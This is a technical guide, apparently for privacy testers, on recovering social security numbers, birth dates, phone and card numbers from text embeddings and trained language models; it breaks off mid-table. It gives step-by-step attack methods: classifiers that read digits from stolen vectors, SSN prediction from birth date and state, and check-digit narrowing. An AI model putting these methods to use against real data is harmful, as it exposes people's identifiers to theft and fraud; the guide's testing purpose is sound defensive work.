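# Extracting social security numbers and other fixed-format personal data from text embeddings and language models

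## How personal numbers end up in text embeddings and trained models

A fixed-format string, such as a US social security number (SSN), birth date or phone number, follows a known rule for its length, character types and parts. An SSN has nine digits, divided into an area number, a group number and a serial number. Embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search, and language models, which learn from text during training, now routinely process text containing such strings. Researchers have recovered personal data from both kinds of model. The known format helps an attacker, who can list the possible values and use the model to narrow the list.

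Suppose a customer writes this to a company's support desk:

> Hi, my refund still hasn't come. Name is Dale Pruitt, social is 666-48-1357. Can someone look at this?

Pruitt is fictional, and the number cannot belong to anyone because the Social Security Administration does not issue SSNs that begin with 666. The company computes an embedding of the message and stores it in a search database so that staff can find similar complaints. It also adds the message to the old messages it uses to train a language model to draft replies.

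### Cutting the number into tokens

Both routes begin with a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into units from a fixed vocabulary. The units are tokens. A common word is usually one token and a rare name may be two or three, but for digits the rule depends on the model. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, listed three rules in use, and Pruitt's number comes out differently under each:

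| Rule | Some models that use it | 666481357 | 666-48-1357 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token per digit | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Qwen | 6 / 6 / 6 / 4 / 8 / 1 / 3 / 5 / 7 | the same, plus hyphens |
| Groups of three from the left | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 | 666 / 481 / 357 | 666 / - / 48 / - / 135 / 7 |
| Whatever digit groups were frequent when the vocabulary was built | GPT-3, GPT-J | varies from number to number | varies |

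The last rule is byte pair encoding with no special treatment of numbers. It builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces of text, so 710 may have its own token while 711 does not. Most newer models use a different rule. *IGC* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes, and *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's recent open models also have a token for every one-, two- and three-digit number.

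Hyphens change how an SSN is split into tokens. With hyphens, the area number 666 and the group number 48 are each a single token. Without them, the middle token is 481, which joins the group number to the first digit of the serial number. Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3.5 added long numbers correctly 75.6% of the time when they were written plainly and 97.8% of the time when commas forced a different grouping. They did not test SSNs or memorization, but it still seems wise for a tester to try the number both with and without hyphens, and to run it through the tokenizer of the system under test.

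### The first route: a vector in a search database

An embedding model is a neural network that computes one vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and each token's vector also depends on the tokens around it. A search database wants a single vector per text, so the model then combines them. This step is pooling. A common method is to take the average,

$$e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th token and $n$ is the number of tokens. Other models keep only the vector at one designated position, such as a marker at the start or end of the text. Either way the result, $e$, is the embedding of the message, typically several hundred to a few thousand numbers long. Texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors, which is what makes the search work: the software embeds a query such as "refund not received" and returns the stored messages whose vectors lie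 closest.

The nine digits of an SSN can survive the averaging. With digits grouped in threes, Pruitt's SSN fills six of roughly thirty tokens, so about a fifth of the terms in the average come from the number itself. The surrounding tokens may also carry traces of it. In a ten-page document, the number's share would be tiny. How much of the number survives varies by model and has to be measured.

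Companies store text as embeddings partly so that they can look up relevant passages and add them to a language model's prompt as a source of facts. Zhu, Shao and colleagues (2024) describe this as a promising remedy for made-up answers in *Understanding Privacy Risks of Embeddings Induced by Large Language Models*. They also warn that earlier experiments had partly reconstructed the original text from its embedding, an attack known as embedding inversion.

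The attacker on this route has a stolen vector and can query the embedding model. Query access is often easy to get, since many companies use a public model or a commercial one that anyone can pay for. With it, the attacker can write thousands of messages like Pruitt's with different numbers in them, embed each one, and learn how the vector changes with the digits.

The attacker has the vectors but not the text. Many databases store the two together, and a thief who takes both doesn't need to recover anything from the vectors. The test is therefore worth running where vectors are stored or shared without the text, such as in a backup, with an outside hosting company or in a shared research file.

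An attacker who recovers all nine digits from the vector has clearly succeeded. A partial result can also do harm. Banks and call centres often ask for the last four digits of an SSN to confirm who is calling, and a shortlist of five candidates that includes the right number is nearly as useful as the number itself. A tester should decide in advance which of these results count as success and what the attacker already knows. For example, the attack is easier if the attacker knows that the text is a support message with an SSN near the end.

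### The second route: a line of training data

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Multiplying these next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole text, which Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, write as

$$\Pr(x_1,\ldots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

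Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the tokens that really came next in the training texts more probable. Carlini and colleagues point out that a model could do this perfectly by memorizing what follows every opening in the training set. On average, models trained on huge datasets do not memorize this way, and they predict training text only slightly better than new text. But that average covers billions of lines, so the difference can be small even if a model has memorized some of them. The same researchers showed that a model can reproduce individual training texts word for word.

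In Pruitt's message, the difference would appear right after "Dale Pruitt, social is". A model that has learned only the format of SSNs would spread its probability over roughly a thousand three-digit openings, while one that has memorized the message would put far more than its share on 666, then on the hyphen, then on 48, and so on to the end. Memorizing here means retaining a particular string beyond what general patterns would let the model predict.

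Pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage of training, uses an enormous general collection of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning comes last and is a shorter round on a narrower set, such as the company's old support messages. King and Saade (2026) note in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* that models are more likely to memorize data from late in training, and may be more likely to memorize uncommon data. An SSN in a fine-tuning set is both uncommon and seen late in training, so the company's own small training run may well be a bigger danger to Pruitt than anything a large developer scraped from the web.

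The message could also reach a large developer if Pruitt or a support agent pasted it into a public chatbot. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six US developers and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. Retraining can also include files that users upload, according to King and Saade, who found little information on whether developers remove identifying details first. Because these policies cover only what companies permit themselves to do, they can't be used to estimate how many SSNs end up in training data.

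On this route, the attacker can query the trained model but cannot see its parameters. Carlini and colleagues assumed an attacker who can obtain the probability of any sequence. This helps in extracting a fixed-format string, because the attacker can score each candidate number and see which the model ranks highest. Some services return only text, so the attacker has to generate many replies and search them, which is slower and will miss a number that the model ranks second. A tester who can get probabilities should use them even if customers never will, since a test on text alone can make a model look safer than it is.

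Success is harder to define for language models than for embeddings. Carlini and colleagues call a string extractable if some opening text makes it the model's most likely continuation of that length. They acknowledge that this could make any string extractable, because a model asked to repeat a sentence will usually do so, and they kept their prompts short for that reason. Their attack aimed to recover any training text, but a company worried about Pruitt also needs to know about targeted attacks, in which the attacker has a name and wants the matching number. In both kinds of attack, a number counts as a success only if it is a real one from the training data, since a language model can make up many plausible SSNs.

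A number can also be in an assistant's files or the current conversation, where the assistant can copy it without having memorized it. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) reports scanning all 1,801,350 lines of the text behind its search index to make sure that none of the phone numbers under test could have come from there.

### How common such numbers are in training data

Nobody has a good figure for how many SSNs appear in web text. In *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023) searched C4, a cleaned web collection of about 365 million documents, with Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector of personal data. Presidio flagged 2.35 million strings as SSNs. The researchers checked a random sample of 200 by hand and found no SSNs, only book numbers, property listings, part numbers and the like. A simple pattern search flagged 5.34 million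 and did no better.

Although a random sample of 200 detections contained no real SSNs, the true share could still be as high as about 1.5% by the usual statistical rule of thumb, which would mean some 35,000 SSNs among Presidio's detections. Subramani and colleagues did find some in the documents with the most detections, where a dump listed dead people's SSNs with their full names and locations.

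Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) also found personal numbers in image data. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, they audited a random 0.1% of CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned web images. In those 12.8 million samples, Presidio flagged about 4,100 government identifiers in captions and 2,800 in text inside the images. Many were false alarms, but manual inspection found real SSNs, passports, driver's licences and credit cards. One SSN was in a military document that an account in the person's own name had apparently posted on social media. A second site had copied the image, so deleting the original post would not have removed it from the web.

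The one careful count covers 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco litigation, a standard benchmark for document classification. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, report that the pages, annotated by hand, contain 2,342 SSNs, about one for every 170 pages, along with 12,800 birth dates and 1,801 home phone numbers. Employers of the period used SSNs as staff identifiers, so this rate is a poor estimate for the web, but it may indicate the risk for a company about to train on its own personnel files.

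Larson and Leach also found that Presidio detected 97% of the pages with SSNs and Microsoft's Azure service detected 70%. Together with the C4 result, this suggests that Presidio misses few real SSNs in documents like these, but that its false alarms far outnumber real SSNs on web text, so a tester counting SSNs in a training set has to allow time to check its matches by hand.

The evidence for phone numbers is stronger. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) estimates that the Pile, a well-known open training collection, contains about 278,000 US and Canadian numbers, plus 29,000 written with the country code. Each estimate is the number of raw detections (1.28 million for the first group) multiplied by the share that proved genuine in a hand-checked sample. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts 27,262 phone numbers in the Enron email archive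 that also appear in the Pile.

Developers filter training data for some personal information, but usually not for SSNs. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open collection of three trillion tokens, reports masking email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in the 0.02% of its web documents with up to five matches, and dropping the 0.001% with six or more. The cleaning of FineWeb-2, a large multilingual web collection, covers email and public IP addresses, but *EngGPT2* (2026) acknowledges that names and phone numbers may remain. Neither description of the filtering mentions SSNs.

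### The order of a test

The tester first calculates how many values the format allows, given what the attacker already knows, and how often an attacker with no access to the system would guess right. A success rate means very little without this baseline.

If the system stores vectors, the embeddings should be tested next. Classifiers that predict one part of the number are a good first attack because they do not have to reconstruct the text. Attacks that reconstruct the whole text can follow. A team that has not yet chosen an embedding model can run the same tests on several and compare the results.

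Testing a trained model takes some planning because the cleanest measurement uses canaries, which are made-up random strings that the tester adds to the training data before training starts. After training, the tester tries to extract real data and checks every number that comes out against the training set and the prompt. The team then fixes the problems it found and repeats the same tests with the same settings, so that a lower score can't be due to a change in settings.

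## Counting the possible numbers before testing

Suppose a team tests an attack on its stored vectors and finds the two-digit group number of an SSN in 5% of messages, with five guesses per message. This result is not evidence of a leak. A group number has 99 possible values, so five different guesses made at random, without looking at a vector, would include the right one 5.05% of the time. If the attack instead found all nine digits in 5% of messages, the leak would be very serious, because random guessing would almost never find them.

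The search space is the set of all values that the format allows, given what the attacker already knows. If it contains $N$ equally likely values, an attacker with $k$ guesses and no access to the model or vector succeeds with probability $k/N$. This is the guessing baseline. Often some values are more common than others. A sensible attacker then tries the commonest first, and the baseline is the sum of the $k$ largest probabilities:

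$$B_k = p_{(1)} + p_{(2)} + \cdots + p_{(k)}$$

Large values of $N$ are hard to compare by eye, so researchers usually convert them to bits by taking $\log_2 N$. A space of 20 bits has about a million values, and each fact that rules out half of the remaining values removes one bit. Exposure, the score for planted strings in a later section, is also measured in bits.

### The nine digits of an SSN

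Nine digits allow a billion strings, or 29.9 bits, but some of them can never be SSNs. Under the rules in the Social Security Administration's *What is Social Security Number (SSN) Randomization?*, the area number is never 000, 666 or anything from 900 to 999, the group number is never 00, and the serial number is never 0000. That leaves

$$898 \times 99 \times 9{,}999 = 888{,}931{,}098 \approx 2^{29.7}$$

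The agency's own totals match this count. According to *Will we ever run out of Social Security numbers?* (Nguyen, 2023), it had assigned about 531 million numbers by March 2023 and had about 358 million left, for a total of about 889 million.

The number of possible social security numbers is the product of the possibilities for each part, so the total in bits is the sum of 9.8 for the area number, 6.6 for the group number and 13.3 for the serial number. A single blind guess is right 0.11% of the time for the area, 1% for the group and 0.01% for the serial. A test that scores the parts separately therefore needs a baseline for each.

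Any part of the number the attacker already knows drops out of the product. Someone who knows the last four digits, perhaps from a form that masks the rest, has only 898 × 99 = 88,902 possible numbers left, or 16.4 bits. The SSN has no check digits, according to a paper on the IRS website, so the attacker can't use them to narrow the count further. A formula computes a check digit from the other digits, usually to catch typing errors.

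### Why older numbers are easier to guess

The figure of 29.7 bits is correct only if all valid numbers are equally likely. That is roughly true only of numbers issued since June 25, 2011, when the agency began assigning them at random. Most adults still have a number from the old system because the agency did not replace the older ones.

Before the change, the agency never used an area number above 772, according to the Social Security Administration's *Invalid or impossible Social Security numbers* (2011). That rule hardly helps an attacker, since it still leaves 763 million strings, but the order of assignment helps far more. Each state had its own area numbers. The agency issued serial numbers 0001 to 9999 under one area and group, moved on to the state's next area number, and started a new group after using the state's last area number. The groups followed a fixed order, which *The Story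 of the Social Security Number* (2009) gives as odd numbers from 01 to 09, even from 10 to 98, even from 02 to 08, then odd from 11 to 99.

*Predicting Social Security numbers from public data* (Acquisti and Gross, 2009) uses the example of Oregon, which had five area numbers, 540 to 544. Apart from a few outliers, babies born there in 1996 got group numbers that moved from 47 to 49. The group numbers in that range are all odd, which leaves two, so an attacker who knows only the state and year of birth has 5 × 2 × 9,999 = 99,990 candidates, or 16.6 bits. Oregon went through its five areas in about a year, or about 140 numbers a day, so an exact birthday narrows the range much further.

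This works only if people get their numbers soon after birth. Many used to apply years later, but from 1989 a programme called enumeration at birth spread across the country and made the application part of birth registration.

Acquisti and Gross tested the idea on the Death Master File, a public list of dead people's SSNs with their birth dates and the states where they applied. They used more than half a million records of people born from 1973 to 2003. To predict each person's SSN, they set that person's record aside and used others from the same state with similar birth dates. They guessed the first five digits by choosing the combination that appeared most often in those records. For the last four, they fitted a line to the records' serial numbers by birth date, used it to predict a number, and then tried the numbers above and below it one at a time.

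| What they recovered | Born 1973–1988 | Born 1989–2003 | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five digits, one attempt | 7% | 44% | 0.0013% |
| All nine digits, up to 10 attempts | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.0000013% |
| All nine digits, up to 100 attempts | 0.08% | 0.9% | 0.000013% |
| All nine digits, up to 1,000 attempts | 0.8% | 8.5% | 0.00013% |

The last column is calculated by division, using the areas open before 2011. For the younger group, a thousand attempts did about 65,000 times better than blind guessing. These are national averages, and numbers from states with few births are much easier to predict because they advanced slowly. The method got the first five digits right for 2% of Californians born in 1980 and 90% of Vermonters born in 1995. In some states, the uncertainty about the whole number fell to 11 bits, or about 2,000 candidates.

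To check whether their method, tuned on data about dead people, also worked on the living, Acquisti and Gross tested it on 621 students. They took birthdays and home towns from the students' social network profiles and compared the predictions with the university's records through a procedure that revealed only totals. They got the first five digits right for 6.3% of the students. This is close to the 7% in the table, as expected, because most of the students were born in populous states before enumeration at birth went nationwide.

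Discover's *Researchers Guess Social Security Numbers From Public Data* reported that a Social Security Administration spokesman called the idea that Acquisti had cracked a code "a dramatic exaggeration" and said that no method was foolproof. He was right that the method usually misses, but a guessing baseline is an average success rate, and 44% is very high for one.

An attacker who knows the last four digits, birth date and state of birth of someone born between 1989 and 2003 can complete the SSN on the first try at least 44% of the time, on the national average, without querying any model. A tester who compared this attacker's results with 1 in 88,902 would wrongly attribute to the model what the birth date reveals. If the messages under test contain birth dates and places, or the attacker could look them up, the tester should use a predictor like this one as the baseline.

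The baseline also depends on how many digits must match. Acquisti and Gross note that credit agencies were known to accept an inquiry with only seven of the nine digits correct. Under that rule, ten attempts would be enough to match 9.2% of SSNs issued after 1988, compared with 0.1% if all nine digits had to be correct.

Birth dates don't help predict Social Security numbers issued since June 2011. About 99% of infants' SSNs still come from enumeration at birth, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Enumeration at Birth* (2026), but the digits no longer depend on the date of issue. An attacker guessing a newer number can still rule out many of those issued earlier. The Social Security Administration put the pool available for assignment at about 420 million, so the space for a newer number may be closer to 28.6 bits than 29.7. A person's age doesn't always show whether their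 number was issued before or after the 2011 change. In the Social Security Administration's *Annual Statistical Supplement, 2025* (2025), 44% of the 7.5 million numbers issued in 2024 went to people aged 15 or older.

### Birth dates, phone numbers and check digits

The same method works for other formats, and again the number of digits is a poor guide to the size of the space.

| String | What the attacker knows | Values left | Bits |
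|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | a 100-year range | 36,525 | 15.2 |
| Birth date | the year | 365 or 366 | 8.5 |
| US phone number | the area code | 7,920,000 | 22.9 |
| US phone number | the first six digits | 10,000 | 13.3 |
| 16-digit payment card | the format only | 10¹⁵ | 49.8 |
| 16-digit payment card | the first six digits | 10⁹ | 29.9 |
| 16-digit payment card | the first six and last four digits | 100,000 | 16.6 |
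| Chinese citizen ID | the address code and birth date | 999 | 10.0 |
| Chinese citizen ID | the address code, birth date and sex | about 500 | 9.0 |

Of the 100 million possible eight-digit strings, only about 36,525 are plausible birth dates, one for each day in a century. Most real collections cover a narrower range. A staff file might span fifty years of births, which halves the number of possible dates and removes one bit, and some years will be more common than others. The tester also has to decide how to score 03/04/1990, which is March 4 to an American and April 3 to most Europeans.

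Phone numbers in the US have the format NXX-NXX-XXXX, where N is a digit from 2 to 9 and X is any digit, according to NANPA, which administers the numbering plan the US shares with Canada and other countries. If the area code is known, there are 8 × 10 × 10 × 10,000 = 8 million possible numbers. Excluding the eight three-digit prefixes that are service codes, such as 411 and 911, leaves 7.92 million.

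Payment card numbers have a check digit, set by the Luhn formula. To check a number, one doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. The sum of these results and the remaining digits must be a multiple of ten. For example, payment companies publish the dummy number 4111 1111 1111 1111 for testing. Its doubled digits come to 8 + 7 × 2 = 22 and the other eight come to 8, so the number passes with a total of 30.

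If any one digit of a card number is missing, exactly one value satisfies the check formula. The formula therefore cuts the number of candidates by a factor of ten, or 3.3 bits, no matter which digits the attacker lacks. This matters most when few digits are missing. The first six digits identify the bank and receipts often show the last four, which leaves six hidden digits and a million combinations, of which 100,000 satisfy the formula. Under a newer standard, the first eight digits identify the bank, which leaves only 1,000 valid combinations.

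The Chinese citizen ID has 18 characters: six digits for the place of registration, eight for the birth date, three for a sequence number that is odd for men and even for women, and a check character. If $d_1,\ldots,d_{17}$ are the first 17 digits, the last character is

$$c = \left(12 - \sum_{i=1}^{17} w_i d_i \bmod 11\right) \bmod 11, \qquad w_i = 2^{\,18-i} \bmod 11$$

with X standing for 10. The last character adds nothing to the search space, because anyone who has the other 17 can compute it. With roughly 3,000 address codes and a century of birthdays, the whole format allows about 110 billion IDs, or 36.7 bits, while 18 unrestricted characters of the same types would allow nearly 60. Once an attacker knows where and when a man was born, only 500 remain. A test that reported "16 of 18 characters recovered" for him could be describing an attacker who had learned almost nothing from the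 model.

Check digits also help an attacker correct mistakes. If an attack on a vector produces ten candidate card numbers, each with at most one wrong digit, the attacker can use the check-digit formula to reject every wrong candidate. A fair test lets the attacker do this, and it should not count the check digit as a separate success when the attacker could have computed it.

### Valid numbers that belong to nobody, or to a stranger

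A string can pass every format rule without being anyone's SSN. By Nguyen's figures, the Social Security Administration had assigned about 60% of the valid strings by 2023, and the share has risen slightly since. Many of those numbers belonged to people who have died. According to the agency's *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (2026), its recent database clean-up covered nearly 390 million records. That count suggests that a random valid string has roughly a 44% chance of matching an active record.

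So when a language model makes up an SSN in the right format, it may well produce a real person's number by accident, possibly that of someone who does not appear in the training data. A format check cannot distinguish such an accident from a leak. The Social Security Administration tells its staff that the most reliable way to find out whether it ever assigned a number is to query its master file, but even an assigned number may not have come from the training set. A later section covers how to confirm a suspected leak, but a tester can calculate beforehand how many accidental matches to expect. If a model prints $s$ random valid SSNs and the training set contains $m$ different ones, the expected number of matches is $sm/N$, where $N$ is the number of valid SSNs. For 1,000 printed and 10,000 in training, that is about 0.011, or one match in about ninety such tests. However, models do not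 generate digits uniformly, and a common sequence such as 123-45-6789 could easily appear in both the output and the training set.

The format rules also determine which numbers are safe to use in a test. Strings that begin with 9 are never SSNs, but they are a poor choice because, as Nguyen notes, US taxpayer numbers for people who cannot get an SSN always start with that digit. Numbers that the Social Security Administration labels "void" are also a poor choice, because the agency may still find their owners. Its report *Void Social Security Numbers (SSNs)* (2010) uses the word for numbers that the agency has assigned but that have no identity attached, sometimes because it lost the paperwork.

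Numbers with area 666, like Dale Pruitt's, avoid both problems but are easier to guess. If every test number starts with 666, an attacker gets the area right every time, and only 99 × 9,999 = 989,901 possibilities remain, or 19.9 bits. To test the area number as well, a team can make a second batch with group 00, such as 123-00-4567, and vary the other two parts. That batch has 898 × 9,999 = 8,979,102 possibilities, or 23.1 bits. The tester should score each batch against its own number of possibilities.

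## Recovering part of a number from an embedding with trained classifiers

A segment attack uses a classifier to read one part of a fixed-format string from an embedding. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to choose one answer from a fixed list, such as the twelve months. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Privacy Risks of General-Purpose Language Models* and called it a pattern reconstruction attack. They found it much easier to pick the right month out of twelve than to reconstruct an unknown sentence. When they tried to turn embeddings back into text with a standard text-generating network, they recovered almost nothing useful.

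### How the attack works

The attacker doesn't need any stolen text to train the classifier. Anyone who knows the format can make as many labelled examples as they like:

1. Generate random strings that follow the format.
2. Send each string to the embedding model and keep the vector that comes back.
3. Label each vector with the wanted part of its string, such as the birth month.
4. Train a classifier to predict the label from the vector.
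5. Run the classifier on the stolen vector.

In a test, the vectors in step 5 come from other strings that the tester generated but did not use for training, so the tester knows the right answers.

Pan and colleagues state the attack formally. Let $x$ be a text, $f$ the embedding model and $z = f(x)$ the vector. A publicly known rule $P$ extracts the sensitive part, $s = P(x)$. For the birth date in a Chinese citizen ID, the rule is to take characters 7 to 14. The attack is a map

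$$A : z \mapsto s$$

and it succeeds when $A(f(x)) = P(x)$. The attacker can apply $P$ to every string they generate, which is where the labels come from, but not to the stolen vector, whose text is missing. The classifier estimates the probability of each possible $s$ from $z$ alone. Training on $m$ examples adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make the correct labels more probable, usually by minimizing

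$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_\theta\big(P(x_i)\mid f(x_i)\big)$$

The attack assumes that the attacker has the vector, knows which model produced it, can query that model and knows the format of the text. A team testing its own system meets all these conditions. A thief might not know the model, but this is weak protection because the vector helps identify it. Of the eight models that Pan and colleagues tested, three produce vectors of 1,024 numbers and five produce vectors of 768, so the vector's length alone narrows the choice. *Evaluating Privacy Risks of Deep Learning Based General-Purpose Language Models*, a follow-up covering 13 commercial models, reports identifying the model from the vector with nearly 100% accuracy. It also reports inferring the length of the text with over 70% accuracy on average, which might help a thief pick out short records such as bare ID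 numbers.

### Three small classifiers for a birth date

A single classifier for the whole date would need an output for each of the 36,525 dates in a century, and even a million training examples would include each date only about 27 times. Pan and colleagues trained separate classifiers for the year, month and day, which together need about 100 + 12 + 31 = 143 outputs. These can express 100 × 12 × 31 = 37,200 dates, including 675 impossible ones, such as February 30, that an attacker can discard. Splitting the date also reduces the number of training examples needed, since every random ID is an example for all three classifiers. A thousand IDs contain about ten examples of each year, 83 of each month and 32 of each day, but omit most full dates.

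The experiment used 1,000 randomly generated citizen IDs. The classifiers were three-layer neural networks with 400, 25 and 200 hidden units (the intermediate values between a network's input and output). Training ran for 100,000 iterations and took less than 30 minutes on a PC, so an attacker would need little computing power.

On embeddings from Transformer-XL, an early Google language model, the classifiers for the three parts of the date were right 72.5%, 80.2% and 83.9% of the time. (A later section compares the other seven models.) Multiplying the rates gives the rate for the whole date:

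$$0.725 \times 0.802 \times 0.839 = 0.488$$

The attack recovered the whole date 48.8% of the time, roughly 18,000 times the success rate of blind guessing, which is about one in 36,000. Pan and colleagues report a baseline of 0.0001 for the whole date, but multiplying the chances of guessing the year, month and day (1/100 × 1/12 × 1/31) gives about 0.000027. The discrepancy doesn't matter for a result this high, but it could mislead someone with a much weaker attack, because a success rate of 0.01% would match the reported baseline despite being almost four times chance.

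Multiplying the three rates gives the exact rate for whole dates only if the classifiers make their mistakes independently. The true rate is higher than the product if they tend to fail on the same IDs, and lower if they tend to fail on different ones. Given only the three rates, it could be anywhere from 36.6% to 72.5%. A tester who has the individual predictions can get the exact rate by counting the dates with all three parts right.

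A birth date is sensitive on its own, but it is less than half of the information in the ID. With the date known, there are still about 3,000 possible address codes and 999 sequence numbers, which leaves about three million IDs. Pan and colleagues did not try to recover the other characters, so it is unknown whether the classifiers could have done so. That may depend partly on where the characters sit in the string.

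### Why the position of a digit matters

Pan and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on genome sequences of 20 nucleotides, each written as one of four letters. They predicted the letter at each position from embeddings produced by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Accuracy was 62.4% on average and 98.2% at the best position, compared with 25% for random guessing. Letters near the ends of the sequence were easier to recover than those in the middle.

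Evaluations should report accuracy for each digit, because an average over positions can hide a serious leak. Suppose an attack on SSNs gets 62% of digits right. If its accuracy is the same for every digit and the errors are independent, it gets all of the last four digits right about 15% of the time. But the average would also be 62% if the attack had 95% accuracy on each of the last four digits and 36% on each of the first five. With independent errors, it would then get all of the last four digits right for 81% of the numbers.

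The way a model pools its token vectors may partly explain why the final letters were easy to recover. Pan and colleagues used the vector at the last position as the embedding of the whole text, and the final letters are close to that position. This wouldn't explain why the first letters were also easy, and a model that averages its token vectors may behave differently.

More recent embedding models seem to give more weight to the beginning of a text. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted irrelevant text into documents or removed text from them, and measured the change in the embedding by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Changes at the start of a document reduced the similarity by up to 12.3% more than changes at the end. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval*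 (2025) compares the embedding of a full text with separate embeddings of its beginning, middle and end. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the beginning was the most similar to the full text on two datasets, with similarities of 0.87, 0.75 and 0.73 for the three parts on one and 0.90, 0.74 and 0.78 on the other.

These two studies measured how much each passage contributes to the embedding as a whole, not whether digits can be recovered from it. A passage could contribute little and the number in it could still be recoverable. Even so, their results are a good reason to place test numbers at the start, middle and end of messages and score each position separately. Dale Pruitt's SSN comes after his complaint and his name, which could make it harder to recover than a number in the first line of a form.

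### What changes when the number is in a sentence

Each text in the citizen ID experiment contained only an ID. This is realistic for a database that embeds each field separately, but the embedding of a support message that contains an ID also encodes the surrounding text.

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested how the surrounding words affect how well an embedding distinguishes numbers. They wrote a thousand versions of a sentence about a shareholder called John Smith, changing only the size of his holding, from 1 to 1,000. They embedded the sentences with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a recent open model, and compared the embeddings of sentences with neighbouring numbers. Almost all the similarities were close to 1. Neighbouring numbers were easier to tell apart when embedded alone. The researchers concluded that the context takes up most of the embedding's capacity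 and weakens the signal from the number.

When two sentences differ only in a number, the shared words contribute much the same thing to both embeddings and push their cosine similarity towards 1, even if the digits change the embeddings in a consistent way. This makes the number harder to recover, but less so than the high similarity suggests, because a classifier trained on thousands of such sentences can learn to ignore the part that never changes. Messages whose wording varies are likely to be harder, because the classifier must also separate the effect of the digits from that of the words.

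Deng and colleagues also fitted a linear formula that predicts the number in a sentence from the sentence's embedding, which is close to a segment attack. Their results are hard to read. They report the fit as adjusted $R^2$, a score that normally can't exceed 1, and all 13 of their values do. The probable cause is that the vectors contain more numbers than there were test sentences. With $n$ test sentences and vectors of length $p$, the standard formula is

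$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1 - (1 - R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}$$

When $p$ is larger than $n$, the fraction is negative, so a higher score means a worse fit. Deng and colleagues held back 30% of a thousand-item dataset for testing, so $n$ was presumably 300. On that assumption, the 1.03 they report for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small corresponds to an ordinary $R^2$ of about 0.88, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The 4.98 for MiniLM-L6, a much smaller model, corresponds to an $R^2$ slightly below zero, which is worse than predicting the average every time. If this reading is right, the rough size of a number was quite easy to recover from some embeddings, even with a sentence around it. Exact digits would be harder to recover, because an $R^2$ of 0.88 leaves a typical error of about a third of the numbers' standard deviation.

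Zhu and colleagues came closest to testing fixed-format strings in ordinary sentences. They tried to identify birth dates from the embeddings of sentences, averaging about 22 words, from Wikipedia biographies. They embedded each candidate date by itself, without training a classifier, and chose the one whose vector was most similar to that of the sentence. With the open model BGE-Large-en, this picked the right date 74.2% of the time. Reconstructing the sentence first and comparing the reconstruction with the candidates worked about equally well, at up to 75.6%. Blood pressure readings in hospital triage notes, which averaged 54 words, were harder to identify. The direct method found 43.1% of them, and the method using reconstructed text found at most 25.4%.

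These high rates can't be carried over to SSNs. Zhu and colleagues don't give the number of candidate dates, so there is no baseline to compare with 74.2%. The birth dates of people with Wikipedia biographies are also public, so a model that has learned them could in principle supply the date from the name without reading it from the vector, which it couldn't do with random digits. Zhu and colleagues left out phone numbers and addresses because these can identify a particular person, and the same concern may be one reason published results on SSNs are so scarce.

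Two other papers address the question indirectly. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) reports that an attack that doesn't query the target model recovered 98.84% of ages from clinical notes, compared with 7.79% for a direct attack. An age has about as many possible values as the group number of an SSN. Anyone reusing this measure should require the exact age, because otherwise an attack that printed a random age in every sentence would score perfectly. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested commercial embedding models with an attack that reconstructs whole texts, but state that their results do not establish how often sensitive attributes can be recovered.

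### Building the test for SSNs

No published study appears to have run a segment attack on SSNs inside sentences, so a tester has to extend the design of Pan and colleagues. The main change is in step 1, where the tester generates whole messages by replacing the personal details in support messages with invented names and numbers.

The training messages should resemble those in the real system as closely as possible. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues trained classifiers to detect from Google's BERT embeddings whether a medical description mentioned a given body part. Average accuracy was 99.8% when the attacker had similar texts to train on and 74.8% without them. A tester who trains on stiff, artificial sentences could therefore underestimate an attacker who has seen a few of the company's real messages.

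Researchers can reuse each message with many different numbers, with and without hyphens, but all copies of a message must then stay together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise some test messages will have the same wording as training messages, and the result will apply only to an attacker who already knows the wording of the target messages. That case is worth testing separately, because many SSNs appear in form letters that anyone can obtain.

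The inserted numbers are random and unrelated to the rest of the message, so any success clearly above the baseline must come from traces of the digits in the vector. Real SSNs would not support this conclusion, because a classifier could learn to predict an older person's area number from a home town mentioned in the text.

The inserted numbers should come from the two batches of impossible SSNs described earlier, one with area 666 and one with group 00. Neither batch varies all nine digits, so the rate for complete SSNs can only be estimated by combining the area result from the group 00 batch with the group and serial results from the area 666 batch.

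The tester then has to decide how to divide the number among classifiers:

| Division | Classifiers | Total outputs | Blind success on each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole SSN | 1 | 888,931,098 | about one in 889 million |
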